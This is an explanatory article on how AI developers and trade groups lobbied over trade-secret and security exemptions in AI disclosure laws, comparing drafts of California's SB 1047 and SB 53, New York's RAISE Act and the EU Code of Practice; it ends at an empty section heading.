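# Industry lobbying for confidentiality exemptions in AI legislation

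## How AI disclosure laws let information be withheld

Confidentiality exemptions in AI legislation let developers withhold information that they would otherwise have to publish or give to a government body. Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drafted disclosure requirements for companies that build frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. These companies typically have to publish a safety framework, which is a written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents to a public authority. They may also have to publish a report on each new model. All of the texts let companies withhold some information on the ground that disclosing it would reveal trade secrets or help attackers, and developers and their trade groups have lobbied over how much companies can withhold.

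### The four instruments

SB 1047 was a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The version that legislators passed in August 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers of very large models to publish a redacted safety framework, undergo yearly outside audits and refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

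Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains. The final version appeared in July 2025.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047 and focuses on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

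New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it through chapter amendments, which in New York change a bill after signature on terms agreed with the governor. She signed the rewritten act on 27 March 2026, and it now closely tracks the California law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

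### What a trade secret is

Section 3426.1 of California's Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defines a trade secret as information, such as a formula, method, technique or process, that meets two conditions. It must be valuable, or potentially valuable, because neither the public nor anyone else who could profit from it generally knows it, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

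Article 2 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information is secret if people in the circles that normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it. The test applies to the information "as a body" or in its precise configuration, so a company can own a secret combination of parts that are each well known. Dubey's *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (2026) points out that this was the first definition common to all the member states.

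Both definitions are broad, and could cover a company's procedure for testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The procedure is a method, it may well be valuable to a rival, and the company probably guards it. Under both definitions, information can qualify even if the public has a good reason to want it. Companies don't have to register trade secrets, so in practice they make the first judgement about what counts.

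Only two of the four instruments define "trade secret." SB 1047 used the definition in section 3426.1. The RAISE Act as first signed, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, had its own definition, which was close to California's but also excluded information that others could readily work out by proper means. SB 53 refers to "trade secrets" without defining them, and the rewritten RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no definition either.

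Publishing a trade secret ends its legal protection because secrecy is part of the definition. California's model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4402* (2007), quotes a court's description of trade secrets: "Their only value consists in their being kept private." Once a company posts its testing method on a website, the method is generally known and no longer qualifies. The company also has no claim against anyone who copies the method from the site, because misappropriation in California depends on improper means, such as theft, bribery or espionage, or on the breach of a duty of secrecy. A patent holder gets exclusive rights for a time in return for publishing an invention, but the owner of a trade secret gets none and cannot undo the publication.

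Giving a document to a regulator in confidence need not end its trade-secret protection. Competitors still do not know the contents, and a company that insists on confidentiality can plausibly say that it took reasonable steps to keep them secret. The trade-secret argument is therefore strong against publication but much weaker against telling the state, provided the state can keep the document confidential.

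### The security argument

Companies and legislators also defend withholding on safety and security grounds. A safety document may describe how to cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis of SB 53, recounts a classroom exercise at MIT in which students got around chatbots' safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. A full write-up of such a test, including the prompts that worked, would help others get around the safeguards too. Cybersecurity raises a similar problem. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves, and too exact a description would help someone steal them.

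A company loses money if a rival learns its trade secret, but if an attacker learns how to defeat a safeguard, the victims may be people with no connection to the company. A company can choose to give up a trade secret, and some publish more than the law requires, but it has no comparable right to accept a security risk on behalf of everyone else. A description of a weakness also becomes much less dangerous once the developer has fixed it, while a valuable method may stay valuable for years.

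California's constitution requires the legislature to justify, in formal findings, any statute that limits public access to official documents. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature relied on the security argument, writing that incident reports, internal risk assessments and employee reports might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The findings do not mention trade secrets, although trade secrets are the first ground the act lists for companies to redact their own published documents.

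A single paragraph of a safety framework can be sensitive for both commercial and security reasons, and an outsider cannot tell which reason led the company to withhold it. Because the company would itself be harmed by losing a trade secret, it has some incentive to describe a commercial concern as a security one.

### Five ways to keep information from readers

A trade secrets clause is one of several parts of a law where drafters can limit disclosure. The table lists five and shows what information the public and the regulator still receive in each case.

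| Way of withholding | What the public sees | What the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction clause | The document, with passages blacked out | The full text if the law grants access; otherwise the redacted copy |
| Confidential filing in place of publication | Nothing | The filed document |
| Public-records exemption | Nothing, even on request | The filed document |
| Lower level of detail | A thinner document | Usually the same thinner document |
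| Removal of the duty | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it |

Readers can at least see that something is missing when a document is redacted. SB 1047 allowed redactions only where "reasonably necessary" to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that was confidential under state or federal law. The Attorney General could ask for the unredacted text, so the redactions withheld information only from the public. The original RAISE Act similarly entitled state officials to a copy redacted only as far as federal law required. SB 53 requires a company to keep the unredacted text for five years but gives no state body an express right to see it. Whether a regulator can see redacted material thus depends on a separate access provision, which is easy to miss when comparing only the permitted grounds for redaction.

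Some disclosure rules require companies to file documents confidentially with officials instead of publishing them. Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months by default, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The EU Code has a similar arrangement for information about how a company built its model. Signatories supply it on request to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, and to companies that build products on the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the Code only recommends publication. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, has criticised the Code on this point and proposed public reporting.

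**Public-records exemptions** prevent the public from using records requests to obtain certain documents that companies file with agencies. California's Public Records Act and New York's freedom-of-information law let members of the public request documents that agencies hold, so a company that files a sensitive document may reasonably worry about who will ask for it. California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of risk from internal use and reports from employees. New York's rewritten act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments, and the exemption still applies when the receiving office passes a report to another agency.

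These exemptions apply to whole documents, including passages that contain neither a secret nor a hazard. Officials instead publish an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The report must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets.

A law can also let developers withhold information by **requiring less detail**. This is the hardest method to notice because it can depend on a single word. When a large developer releases a new frontier model in California, it must publish "summaries" of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. A summary can be a few lines long, and the developer does not have to mark or justify what it leaves out, as it would with a redaction. Even careful readers miss this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the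 requirement correctly in one part of its analysis, but in another told legislators that the report "must include the results of any risk assessments". Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), a note to the law firm's clients, likewise says that developers must publish the results.

The laws also differ slightly in how much detail they require. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe "how" the developer approaches a list of topics, while the New York act requires a description "in detail". SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them.

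If legislators delete a disclosure requirement, companies have nothing to redact or file, and may never create the document. SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits from 2026 and the publication of redacted audit reports. An earlier version of SB 53 required audits from 2030, but the signed act requires none. Changing a definition can remove a duty less visibly. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted companies between those figures from the heavier duties.

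Redaction clauses and public-records exemptions are exemptions in the ordinary sense, because they leave the disclosure duty in place and exclude some information from it. Legislators change the duty itself, but not the exemption clause, when they require summaries instead of results or drop an audit. They also change the duty when they let a company file a document with an agency instead of posting it on its website, though this usually keeps the document from the public only if a public-records exemption covers it. The distinction matters for judging lobbying because a company that fails to get a wider redaction clause may lose very little if legislators shrink the document that the clause applies to.

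### Comparing requests with drafts

Each comparison starts with a request that a developer or trade group put on record, for example in a letter to a committee or a response to a consultation. It then compares the last text before the request with the first relevant text after it. The request counts as met if the later text does what the group asked, partly met if the text moved in that direction but stopped short, and refused if it did not change or moved the other way. These judgments are based on the effect of the change, since drafters often grant a request in their own words.

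Telling whether lobbying changed a bill requires the earlier text, because lobbyists sometimes ask for what a bill already contains. For example, a trade group might write that a bill must protect trade secrets when the draft already protects them. The same protection in the final law would not show that the group had won a change.

Requests are easiest to trace in California, where a group can formally "oppose unless amended", meaning it will drop its opposition if legislators make certain changes. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, held that position on SB 53 in September 2025. Groups also make requests in private meetings, which leave no text to compare.

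Even when a later draft matches a request, the request may not have caused the change. The Assembly committee wrote that legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", which is unusually direct evidence of motive. But the committee was describing a list of a dozen changes, and it did not record who had asked for which.

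## SB 1047 in 2024: publication with redactions in place of filing with the state

For its first six months in the legislature, SB 1047 called for developers to send their safety documents to a state office, without requiring them to publish any. In August 2024, legislators amended the bill so that developers would publish the documents with redactions and the state would see the full text only if it asked. The AI developer Anthropic had requested a similar change in July, but with looser rules on redaction and no right of access for the state.

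### The filing system, February to July

As Senator Wiener introduced it on 7 February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. If a developer could not rule out that a large model would have dangerous capabilities, it would have had to write a safety protocol before training the model and "provide a copy of the safety and security protocol to the Frontier Model Division". If the developer changed the protocol, it would have had ten business days to send the new version.

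The framework had to name specific tests, state which results would be reassuring, and give "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". A developer that tested a finished model and judged it safe had to send the Division the "specific methodology and results" of that testing. If the developer could not clear a model this way, it had to certify every year what hazardous capabilities the model had and how likely the framework was to fail. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

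The public would have received none of these documents from the developer. The Division was to "publicly release summarized findings" from the yearly certifications and publish anonymised incident reports. The bill had no redaction clause and needed none, since developers had nothing to publish and the Division was to get everything. The lack of a public-records exemption is harder to explain. To keep its full framework from a rival, a developer would have had to rely on the general exemptions in California's Public Records Act. Developers therefore had reason to object to the original bill on confidentiality grounds, whether or not they did.

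The filing duties remained in the bill through the spring, and by 5 June the California Legislature had required the yearly certification to be made under penalty of perjury. Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed amendments in its analysis of the bill that would change what the state received.

One of these changes removed the filing on test methodology and results. The filing was part of a scheme that let developers exempt a model from most of the bill by certifying that it had no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers could not know this before training the model. The committee quoted the complaint, added that exempting some of these models made little sense anyway, and abolished the scheme. Confidentiality was not part of its reasoning, but the state still lost a detailed filing.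 The loss was modest because the framework still had to describe the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

The committee also made outside audits compulsory from 2028. Previously, the bill had only required the Division to set up an optional accreditation process for auditors. By 3 July, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required developers to include the latest audit report with their yearly certification. The developers' duties still had no redaction clause, and the bill's official digest mentioned no limit on public access to records.

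### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

Anthropic (2024) responded to this version of the bill in a seven-page letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company's position was "support if amended", meaning that it did not support the bill as it stood but committed to supporting it if legislators made all the changes it requested.

Most of the letter is about enforcement. Under the July text, the state could sue a developer over an inadequate framework before any harm occurred. Anthropic thought this premature in a field where nobody yet knew the best practices. It wanted companies to decide what went into their frameworks, and the state to act before harm only if a company failed to write, publish or follow a framework, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, a court could consider the quality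 of the framework in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. The Frontier Model Division would then have little to do, and Anthropic asked legislators to drop it.

The disclosure request followed from this, and Anthropic listed it among its "minor changes". It proposed that developers publish a version of the framework "redacted as appropriate" and keep a copy for five years, "in place of filing" the framework and other documents with the Division.

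For the public, this was an improvement on the July bill, which did not require developers to publish their frameworks. It would have placed little burden on Anthropic, which already had a framework. The company also pointed out that 16 companies had committed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish theirs.

The state would have fared worse, because a regulator would have learned only what any visitor to the company's website could read. "As appropriate" sets no grounds for a redaction and leaves the judgement to the developer, and Anthropic did not propose letting any official see the redacted text. The five-year copy would presumably have served as evidence in a lawsuit after a catastrophe, which fits the company's preference for liability over supervision.

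Anthropic made three other requests that affected how much information would leave a developer:

- It asked legislators to lower their expectations of "completely precise and independently reproducible testing procedures". Frameworks were still changing quickly, it argued, and a developer could not set out every test in full before a training run that might last months.
- It asked them to protect whistleblowers only when they reported false statements about a framework or failures to follow it. The existing wording, it warned, could encourage spurious reports that leaked intellectual property or disrupted companies over matters with little connection to catastrophic risk.
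- It asked them to remove the whistleblower duties on "any contractor or subcontractor", a phrase that it thought might reach "anything from data labelers to food vendors".

In the letter, Anthropic mentioned intellectual property only in its remark about whistleblowers and did not mention trade secrets. It gave no commercial reason for wanting to redact the framework.

### The August amendments

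The bill moved forward on 15 August, according to Tech Policy Press, and legislators amended it on 19 and 22 August. The table compares Anthropic's requests on disclosure and reporting with the bill's text as of 3 July and 22 August. The disclosure provisions did not change again before final passage.

| Anthropic's request | Text of 3 July | Text of 22 August | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a redacted framework instead of filing it | Full copy to the Division; no publication | Redacted copy to the public and the Attorney General; full text to the Attorney General on request | Partly met |
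| Less reproducible detail about tests | Framework must let others repeat the tests | Developer keeps that detail in its own records | Partly met |
| Whistleblower protection only for false statements and breaches of the framework | Covers any breach of the safety duties, and any unreasonable risk | Same scope | Refused |
| No whistleblower duties on contractors | Contractors must notify staff, run a reporting channel and not silence or punish staff | Developer takes over the notices and the channel; contractors still may not silence or punish staff | Partly met |
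| No penalty of perjury | Yearly certification under penalty of perjury | Yearly signed statement | Met |
| 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | Refused |

The August text replaced routine filing with publication, as Anthropic had asked, and required developers to "conspicuously publish a copy of the redacted safety and security protocol". It did not give developers the discretion over redactions that Anthropic had wanted. Anthropic had proposed redactions "as appropriate", but legislators required each one to be "reasonably necessary" for public safety, trade secrets or legal confidentiality, a test that a court could have found a developer had failed. The text also gave the Attorney General access to the unredacted protocol, which Anthropic had not proposed. Developers had to keep that version for as long as the model was in use plus five years, longer than Anthropic had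 suggested.

In the August text, the state gave up automatic access to the full framework, which under the July text would have gone to an office with staff to deal with it. Someone working for the Attorney General would instead have had to suspect first that a redacted passage mattered.

Legislators also changed what the framework had to contain. The July version of the bill required it to identify "specific tests and test results" that would be sufficient, and to give enough detail for third parties to repeat the testing procedure. The August version required only "a testing procedure" that took reasonable care. The developer would keep the details needed to repeat the tests in a separate file, which an auditor could see if the audit required it but nobody else would routinely receive.

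The published framework could therefore have contained less than the version the Division was due to receive, even before any redactions. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi called transparency the main thing the bill added to existing law. That seems right, but thezvi also thought the public would be able to examine and replicate the test results, and the final text did not give the public that much access.

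Critics of Anthropic's letter doubted that its request on this point was reasonable, arguing that a company that cannot write a test down precisely may not be able to run it reliably. Anthropic's point about timing is harder to dismiss, since a framework written before training can hardly list every test the developer will run months later. Legislators addressed this by having developers record each test when they ran it. The timing problem did not require legislators to keep these records from the state, and they could have given the Attorney General an express right to see them.

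The bill still protected whistleblowers who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a model that posed an unreasonable risk, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". Under Anthropic's narrower wording, an employee who reported a dangerous model would have lost that protection if the company had followed its own framework and had not lied about it. This was a substantial request, because Anthropic also wanted companies to choose what their frameworks contained.

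Legislators dealt with leaks in another way. The bill protected reports made to two state officials or through the developer's internal channel, so the most likely way for a secret to reach a competitor under these provisions was for an official to publish it. The July text let the officials publish a complaint whenever they thought it served the public interest. By 22 August, the bill required them to first remove confidential information and anything likely to endanger the public. This change addressed the worry about intellectual property more directly than Anthropic's own proposal did.

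Anthropic had not asked for a public-records exemption, which would have been unnecessary if developers filed nothing. Once the Attorney General could hold unredacted copies, an exemption mattered in practice, and legislators applied one to both the framework and the audit report. They wrote in their findings that these documents might contain "corporate proprietary information" or information that could threaten public safety. This made commercial secrecy a separate reason for the exemption, which legislators did not do in the findings for SB 53 a year later.

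The exemption was narrower than later ones in California and New York. It did not cover incident reports or the yearly statements of compliance, so a developer that wanted to keep those from a requester would again have had to rely on the general law.

The August text of SB 1047 removed the Frontier Model Division and did not require any other body to take over its job of publishing summaries of developers' yearly statements and anonymised incident reports. Anthropic had asked for the Division's removal, mainly because it feared rigid standards from an agency with no experience of building frontier models. Its letter did not discuss the publications, and their loss was a side effect. Under the final bill, the public could have read developers' frameworks but would have had no regular source of information about incidents.

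The audit requirements, by contrast, became stricter. Legislators brought the first audit forward from 2028 to 2026 and required developers to publish the auditor's report, under the same redaction rules as the framework. Anthropic's July letter did not mention audits. Each year, an outside auditor with access to unredacted material would have read at least some of the passages withheld from the public and reported on whether the company was complying. That report might well have been more useful than the Division's summaries to a reader trying to judge the quality of a redacted framework.

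### The other opponents

Confidentiality seems to have been a minor theme in the industry's case against SB 1047. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents, and quoted two passages from the California Chamber of Commerce. In one, the group objected to the requirement to certify a model before training it. In the other, it objected that developers would have to build in a "full shutdown" capability and might be liable for uses of their models that they could not control, which would make it harder to release models openly. Neither passage concerns trade secrets or redactions.

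The largest companies also had public priorities other than confidentiality. OpenAI's main argument was that the federal government should handle frontier AI, and Meta's was that the bill would discourage open-source releases.

Opponents may have raised trade secrets in private, or in comments that the committee analysis doesn't quote. But it is unsurprising that the quoted objections focus on other issues. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and exposed them to penalties tied to the cost of training it. A group trying to defeat the whole bill had little reason to negotiate over its redaction clause. Anthropic was willing to support an amended bill, so it had to specify the disclosure provisions it wanted.

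### Anthropic's second letter and the veto

On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that the company was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). His letter came a day before the last amendments and addressed the bill as it had left the Appropriations Committee.

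He wrote that legislators had not met some requests, including those about the short deadline for incident reports and "overly expansive whistleblower protections that are subject to abuse". He was also uneasy about the audits. The Government Operations Agency could now set binding rules for auditors, and he thought the state might use them to bring back the prescriptive standards that Anthropic had opposed in July. His unease was not about auditors seeing secrets.

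He did not object to the redaction test or to the Attorney General's access to unredacted text. He complained that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether companies followed their safety plans or what their tests had found, and wrote that transparency here would have "very few downsides". His lack of objection is useful evidence about how burdensome the access right was, because his company would have been subject to it and had proposed a scheme without it. However, this evidence comes from only one company, which favoured publishing frameworks anyway.

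*Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) credits the company with the amendments in its headline. That is plausible for the switch from filing to publication, since the August text closely follows Anthropic's July request, but not for the earlier audits or the Attorney General's access, which Anthropic had not sought. SB 53 later came closer to the company's position on two points that legislators had not conceded in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it allows 15 days for most incident reports and leaves contractors out of its whistleblower protections.

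The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August and the Senate agreed to the amended text the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His veto message objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He did not base the veto on trade secrets or the disclosure provisions, so the message gives no evidence that the Attorney General's right to see unredacted text led to the veto, but SB 53 still left that right out.

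## The EU Code of Practice, November 2024 to July 2025: four drafts and the trade-secret objection

When the EU's drafters began work on the Code of Practice in autumn 2024, the AI Act had already settled that regulators would receive most information about a model in confidence and the public would receive little. The drafters still had to decide how much detail developers would record and whether they would publish their safety documents. Over four drafts, they reduced the detail required and made publication conditional, but kept the regulator's access to the full safety documents. Microsoft and Google objected on trade-secret grounds even to some items that only regulators would have seen.

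### What the AI Act had already settled

Article 53 of the Act applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) reproduces its main provisions. Point (a) requires the company to keep technical documentation for the model, including "its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", and to give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Point (b) requires the company to inform downstream providers, which build AI systems on the model. Point (d) requires a public summary of the training content, the only document the company must publish under Article 53.

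A developer can withhold trade secrets from a downstream company, because point (b) applies "without prejudice to the need to observe and protect intellectual property rights" and trade secrets. Point (a), which covers requests from regulators, has no such reservation. Regulators can therefore ask for documentation that includes trade secrets, but they must keep it confidential under Article 78.

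According to *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), Article 78 requires anyone who receives the documentation to respect its confidentiality, with particular care for intellectual property and trade secrets, and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity. The article has exceptions, such as when the EU's trade-secrets directive protects a person who reveals wrongdoing in the public interest.

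Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when a model's training used more than 10^25 computing operations. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models from theft, but Article 55 does not require them to publish anything.

The Code's two main safety documents, the safety framework and the Safety and Security Model Report, don't appear in the Act. In the report, a developer describes the risks of a particular model and what it has done about them. Companies could therefore argue, with some justification, that requiring them to publish these documents went beyond the law. They could also decline to sign, and the Code would have been of little use without the largest developers.

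### Who had access to the drafters

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The AI Office chose them and required them to have no financial interest in the outcome. They received 427 submissions in a consultation before the first draft and another 354 comments on the draft itself. In the earlier consultation, SIIA, a trade group for nearly 400 software and information companies, warned against rigid transparency requirements that might expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.

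Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. The first took place on 23 October, three weeks before the first draft appeared, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) lists it among that draft's sources. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave other participants two weeks to respond, with a deadline of 28 November.

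Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated this arrangement and published their findings in April 2025. They interviewed insiders, several of them anonymously, and analysed lobbying papers that companies had sent to member states. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest in taking part and that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list of invitations to the developers' workshops.

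About 350 other organisations had no access to the developers' workshops. In the working group meetings, they could not unmute themselves or write comments. They submitted questions in advance through an online platform, where other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. The European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* records a promise to share minutes of the developers' workshops, but sources told the investigators that participants never received them.

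The investigators also looked at Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several large developers, and the Centre had Google, Microsoft and Meta as paying members. Insiders said that the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, thought that these ties could be a political problem but were not automatically a conflict of interest. The investigators did not identify any passage of the Code that the consultants had changed.

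Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the main charge. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that he said nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements. Its March 2025 announcement, *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, again offered dedicated workshops to developers and member states, but said only that the chairs planned to invite civil society to additional ones.

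Holding separate workshops for developers can be defended, since developers know which requirements they can meet and the Code would bind only those who signed it. The claim that the workshops made no difference is harder to defend. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" developers. They did outnumber developers, but they had no separate meeting with the drafters until after the third draft. By then, according to one participant, the organisers were telling them that only minor changes were possible.

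### The documentation requirements in the first two drafts

Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the first draft required developers to document their models' architecture, computing resources and energy consumption. In the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), the drafters then asked participants how the Code should "provide greater detail" on the items in its documentation table and which topics, such as the training process and data, most needed clarification.

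The second draft, published in December 2024, was much more detailed. It contained a table of several pages with one column for regulators and another for downstream companies. Both would have learned the general type of architecture, the number of parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training), the ways the developer acquired its data and the forms of input and output. The drafters reserved the more revealing items for regulators:

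- how the architecture departed from standard practice, "if at all"
- the objective, the optimisation method and the reason for each step or stage of training
- the size of the training data and the share that came from each source
- the names of firms that managed human data workers, with the location and number of those workers
- the number and type of chips, the training time and the computation used
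- the owner and location of the hardware, the energy it consumed and the resulting emissions
- all tests and test results

The public would have had no right to any of this information. The drafters only "encouraged" developers to consider publishing some or all of it. Apart from the summary of training content that the Act itself requires, the argument over documentation was therefore always about what regulators and business customers would see.

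### The papers in the German lobby register

Germany keeps a public register in which companies file the papers they send to its parliament and federal ministries. Each entry lists the company, the recipient and the date, so readers can tell which company filed a paper even if the paper carries no author's name.

Microsoft Deutschland GmbH sent the economy ministry a two-page paper on the second draft on 10 February 2025, according to its register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (Lobbyregister, 2025). The paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, recommended removing information that could be trade secrets and keeping to the wording of the Act. It gave two examples: the description of how a model's architecture departs from standard practices, and information about "each step or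 stage" of training.

Google Germany GmbH's lobby register entry, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (Lobbyregister, 2025), lists two other papers the company filed on the second draft. Google sent the shorter one, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, to the finance ministry on 17 February. In it, Google wrote that the disclosure requirements risked "breaching IP, trade secrets, and creating security risks". It objected to disclosing precise parameter counts and details of training infrastructure and energy use, and to what it considered excessive public transparency. It suggested that developers report bands or categories instead of exact numbers.

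The longer paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, went to the digital ministry on 25 February. It is a joint statement by several unnamed developers and is marked confidential. They repeated Microsoft's two examples and added a third, the number of parameters. They also wanted to replace the description of all tests and results with "a general statement explaining any testing carried out on the model", arguing that test results were likely to contain trade secrets.

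Microsoft's paper and the joint paper contain the same sentence, warning that "overly detailed technical documentation expectations" raise concerns about confidentiality and trade secrets. Corporate Europe Observatory had noticed identical wording in Google's and Microsoft's papers on whether large-scale discrimination should count as a systemic risk, and concluded that the two companies had coordinated. They do seem to have coordinated, which makes the papers weaker evidence than they appear that several companies independently found the same items sensitive.

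The companies sent all three papers after 15 January, the deadline for comments on the second draft. They were lobbying a national government, whose representative on the AI Board would have a say in approving the Code. The joint paper also appeals directly to the chairs and vice-chairs, so the same requests probably reached the drafters by another route, but the register does not record when or how.

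The trade-secret argument was legally weak for the items Microsoft chose, because only regulators would have received them and Article 53 gives developers no right to withhold secrets from regulators. The companies had a stronger argument when they said an item went beyond the Act, though not for every item. The Act's annex expressly calls for the "number of parameters", so it is hard to defend a range as a closer reading of the law. The objection was stronger for the location of data workers, which the annex does not mention.

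### Requests and results in the third draft

In March 2025, the drafters replaced the table with the Model Documentation Form, a template with tick boxes and short text fields.

| Item in the second draft | Request | Third draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the architecture departs from standard practice | Remove (Microsoft, joint paper) | Required only for models with systemic risk, as part of a detailed description of the architecture | Partly met |
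| Objective, method and reason for each step or stage of training | Remove (Microsoft, joint paper) | General description of the main steps or stages | Met |
| Number of parameters, in total and in use at any one time | Use bands (Google, joint paper) | Total to two significant figures, and a band | Partly met |
| All tests and test results | Give a general statement (joint paper) | No item for ordinary models; detailed description for models with systemic risk | Partly met |
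| Number and type of training chips | Use estimate bands (joint paper) | Training time in chip-days, with the type of chip | Partly met |
| Owner and location of training hardware; emissions | Drop these details (joint paper) | Only the energy used in training and how the developer measured it | Met |
| Computation needed for a fixed task once the model is running | Remove or use bands (Microsoft, joint paper) | Kept as a figure | Refused |
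| Location of human data workers | Drop (joint paper) | Dropped, along with the names of the firms | Met |

Developers of ordinary models gained the most. They no longer had to explain how their architecture was unusual, and the form had no field for their test results, although Article 53 lists evaluation results as required documentation. The companies behind these papers gained less, because their most powerful models would count as posing systemic risk. For those models, the drafters still wanted a detailed description of the architecture, including any departures from the standard.

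The change to the training steps mattered for the largest developers. In December the drafters wanted an explanation of every stage, but in March they suggested about 200 words on the main ones. Their sample answer describes a textbook procedure of starting from random weights, training the model to predict the next word, and then adjusting it to human preferences. A developer could write something similar about almost any large language model without revealing how its own differs. The drafters suggested only 20 words for the general description of the architecture.

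The AI Office could still work out some of the details that the drafters removed from the form. The drafters no longer asked how many chips a developer had used, but they asked for the training time in both days and chip-days. The form's sample figures describe a 90-day run that used 400,000 chip-days on one type of Nvidia chip and 200,000 on another. Dividing by 90 gives about 4,400 chips of the first type and 2,200 of the second.

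Oliver and Bommasani presented the form as a way to "streamline" compliance and did not say that they had removed anything to protect trade secrets. But they added limits on who could see the completed form, which partly met the joint paper's demand that the Code distinguish between recipients. The second draft had let national authorities ask developers for the documentation directly, while the third required them to go through the AI Office. Each request had to state its legal basis and purpose, and could cover only items "strictly necessary" for the task. Developers were to give downstream companies their part of the form without waiting for a request.

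These limits are easy to overlook because they leave the list of items unchanged. They reduce the number of offices that hold a developer's secrets, which helps if the main worry is leaks. They also make it harder for a regulator to browse, since it has to know roughly what it is looking for before it can ask.

### From the third draft to the final form

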